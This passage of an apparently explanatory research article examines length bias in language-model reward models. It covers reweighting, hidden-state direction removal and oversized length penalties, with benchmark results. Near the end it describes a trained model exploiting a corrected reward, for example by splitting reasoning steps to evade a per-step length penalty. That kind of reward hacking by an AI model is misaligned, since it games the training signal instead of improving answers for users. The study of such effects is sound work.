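Better data can improve accuracy on all three splits at once. Skywork-Llama-8B, trained on about 26 million curated pairs, scores 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. Reweighting needs no new pairs, but estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors. The same weights can be reused for other models in the family. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family.

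The RM-Bench results also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers used that benchmark both to set the target and to test the method. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, though they consulted it when choosing their settings.

### Removing a direction from the hidden states

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. From their concise and wordy correct answers to grade-school maths questions, they average the last-layer hidden states of each kind and take the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, as the direction $p$. For every new response they then remove the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies along this direction:

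$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

If $p = (1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 4)$, the corrected state is $(0, 4)$. When the reward is a linear function of the hidden state, the correction makes the average rewards of concise and wordy answers equal on the data used to find $p$. Wordiness can still raise or lower the reward of an individual answer.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model preferred a wordy correct answer to an incorrect one. The third column of figures instead shows accuracy after the correction when the two answers were of similar length. An unbiased model should be just as accurate when the correct answer is wordy.

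| Reward model | Wordy, before | Wordy, after | Similar length, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7 | 46.6 | 45.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5 | 75.9 | 78.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0 | 81.4 | 84.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2 | 75.5 | 81.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7 | 69.8 | 75.3 |

For the first four models the correction closed most of the gap, whether the model had rewarded wordiness or penalised it.

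For Skywork-Llama-8B, neither accuracy changed significantly, and neither did the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2, which went from 0.267 to 0.305. A linear classifier trained on this model's hidden states could tell wordy from concise answers with an AUROC of 0.999, and removing a single length direction lowered this to 0.587. The model may therefore give wordy answers lower rewards because of something other than the length direction, such as mistakes introduced when a language model rewrote them.

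On RM-Bench, by contrast, the same model scores 10.5 points higher when the right answer has the richer style. The direction of its bias therefore depends on the test, as it did for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

The correction also made little difference to selection in mathematics. Average accuracy when choosing the best of 64 answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models, whose rewards varied little with length on this task before the correction, changed by 0.2 points or less. For general instructions, the researchers used a new direction found on similar prompts. Four models' corrected choices beat their uncorrected ones slightly or moderately, but those of AllenAI-Llama-8B won only 46.2% of length-controlled comparisons.

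### When a longer response deserves more

Rewarding equally correct steps equally makes sense when the extra text only repeats what was already said, but it is less safe when the correctness label is coarse. Suppose the problem is to solve $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$. One step states that $x$ is 2 or 3. Another factors the equation into $(x-2)(x-3) = 0$ and then gives the same roots. Both steps are correct, but a reader can check only the second without redoing the work. The two steps may deserve equal scores if the reward is meant to predict the final answer, but the longer one deserves more if the reward is meant to encourage reasoning that people can follow. Equalising the scores would then remove a useful distinction that the correctness label doesn't capture.

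A length penalty that is too large can make accuracy worse than no correction. With CoLD's usual penalty of 0.0001 per token, a 100-token step loses 0.01. When Zheng and colleagues raised the penalty to 0.1, the same step lost 10 points, while the reward model's scores range only from 0 to 1. Selection then amounted to picking the solution whose longest step was shortest. Accuracy on MATH-500 with Llama-3-70B fell from 49.2% to 38.8%, compared with 44.8% for the uncorrected model.

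The premise fails more often in conversation, where people have real preferences about length, and Zhao and colleagues suspect this too. In the reweighting experiment, for example, the longer response was better than a short refusal because it answered the question.

Even if a correction removes the reward for length, a language model trained on the corrected reward can still exploit any other feature that raises the reward. For example, it can avoid a penalty on the length of each step by splitting steps. At 0.001 per token, a 200-token step loses 0.2, while two 100-token steps lose 0.1 each. If the solution's score is its lowest step score, the solution then loses only 0.1. In a reinforcement-learning test with CoLD, the trained model became more accurate and wrote less, but Zheng and colleagues do not report whether the number of steps changed.

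Formatting is another possible confound, and RM-Bench varies it along with length. But among training pairs of similar length, the weights that Wang, Donoway and Murfet calculated had almost no correlation with lists or headings. Their correction therefore worked mainly through length, and the corrected reward model could still score formatted responses higher than plain ones of the same length.

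A preference for a confident tone may be harder to correct. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by 22.6 points on average. Removing a separate direction for uncertainty nearly eliminated this penalty. The same technique failed for agreement with the user because it also made the reward models less likely to favour agreement when the user was right.
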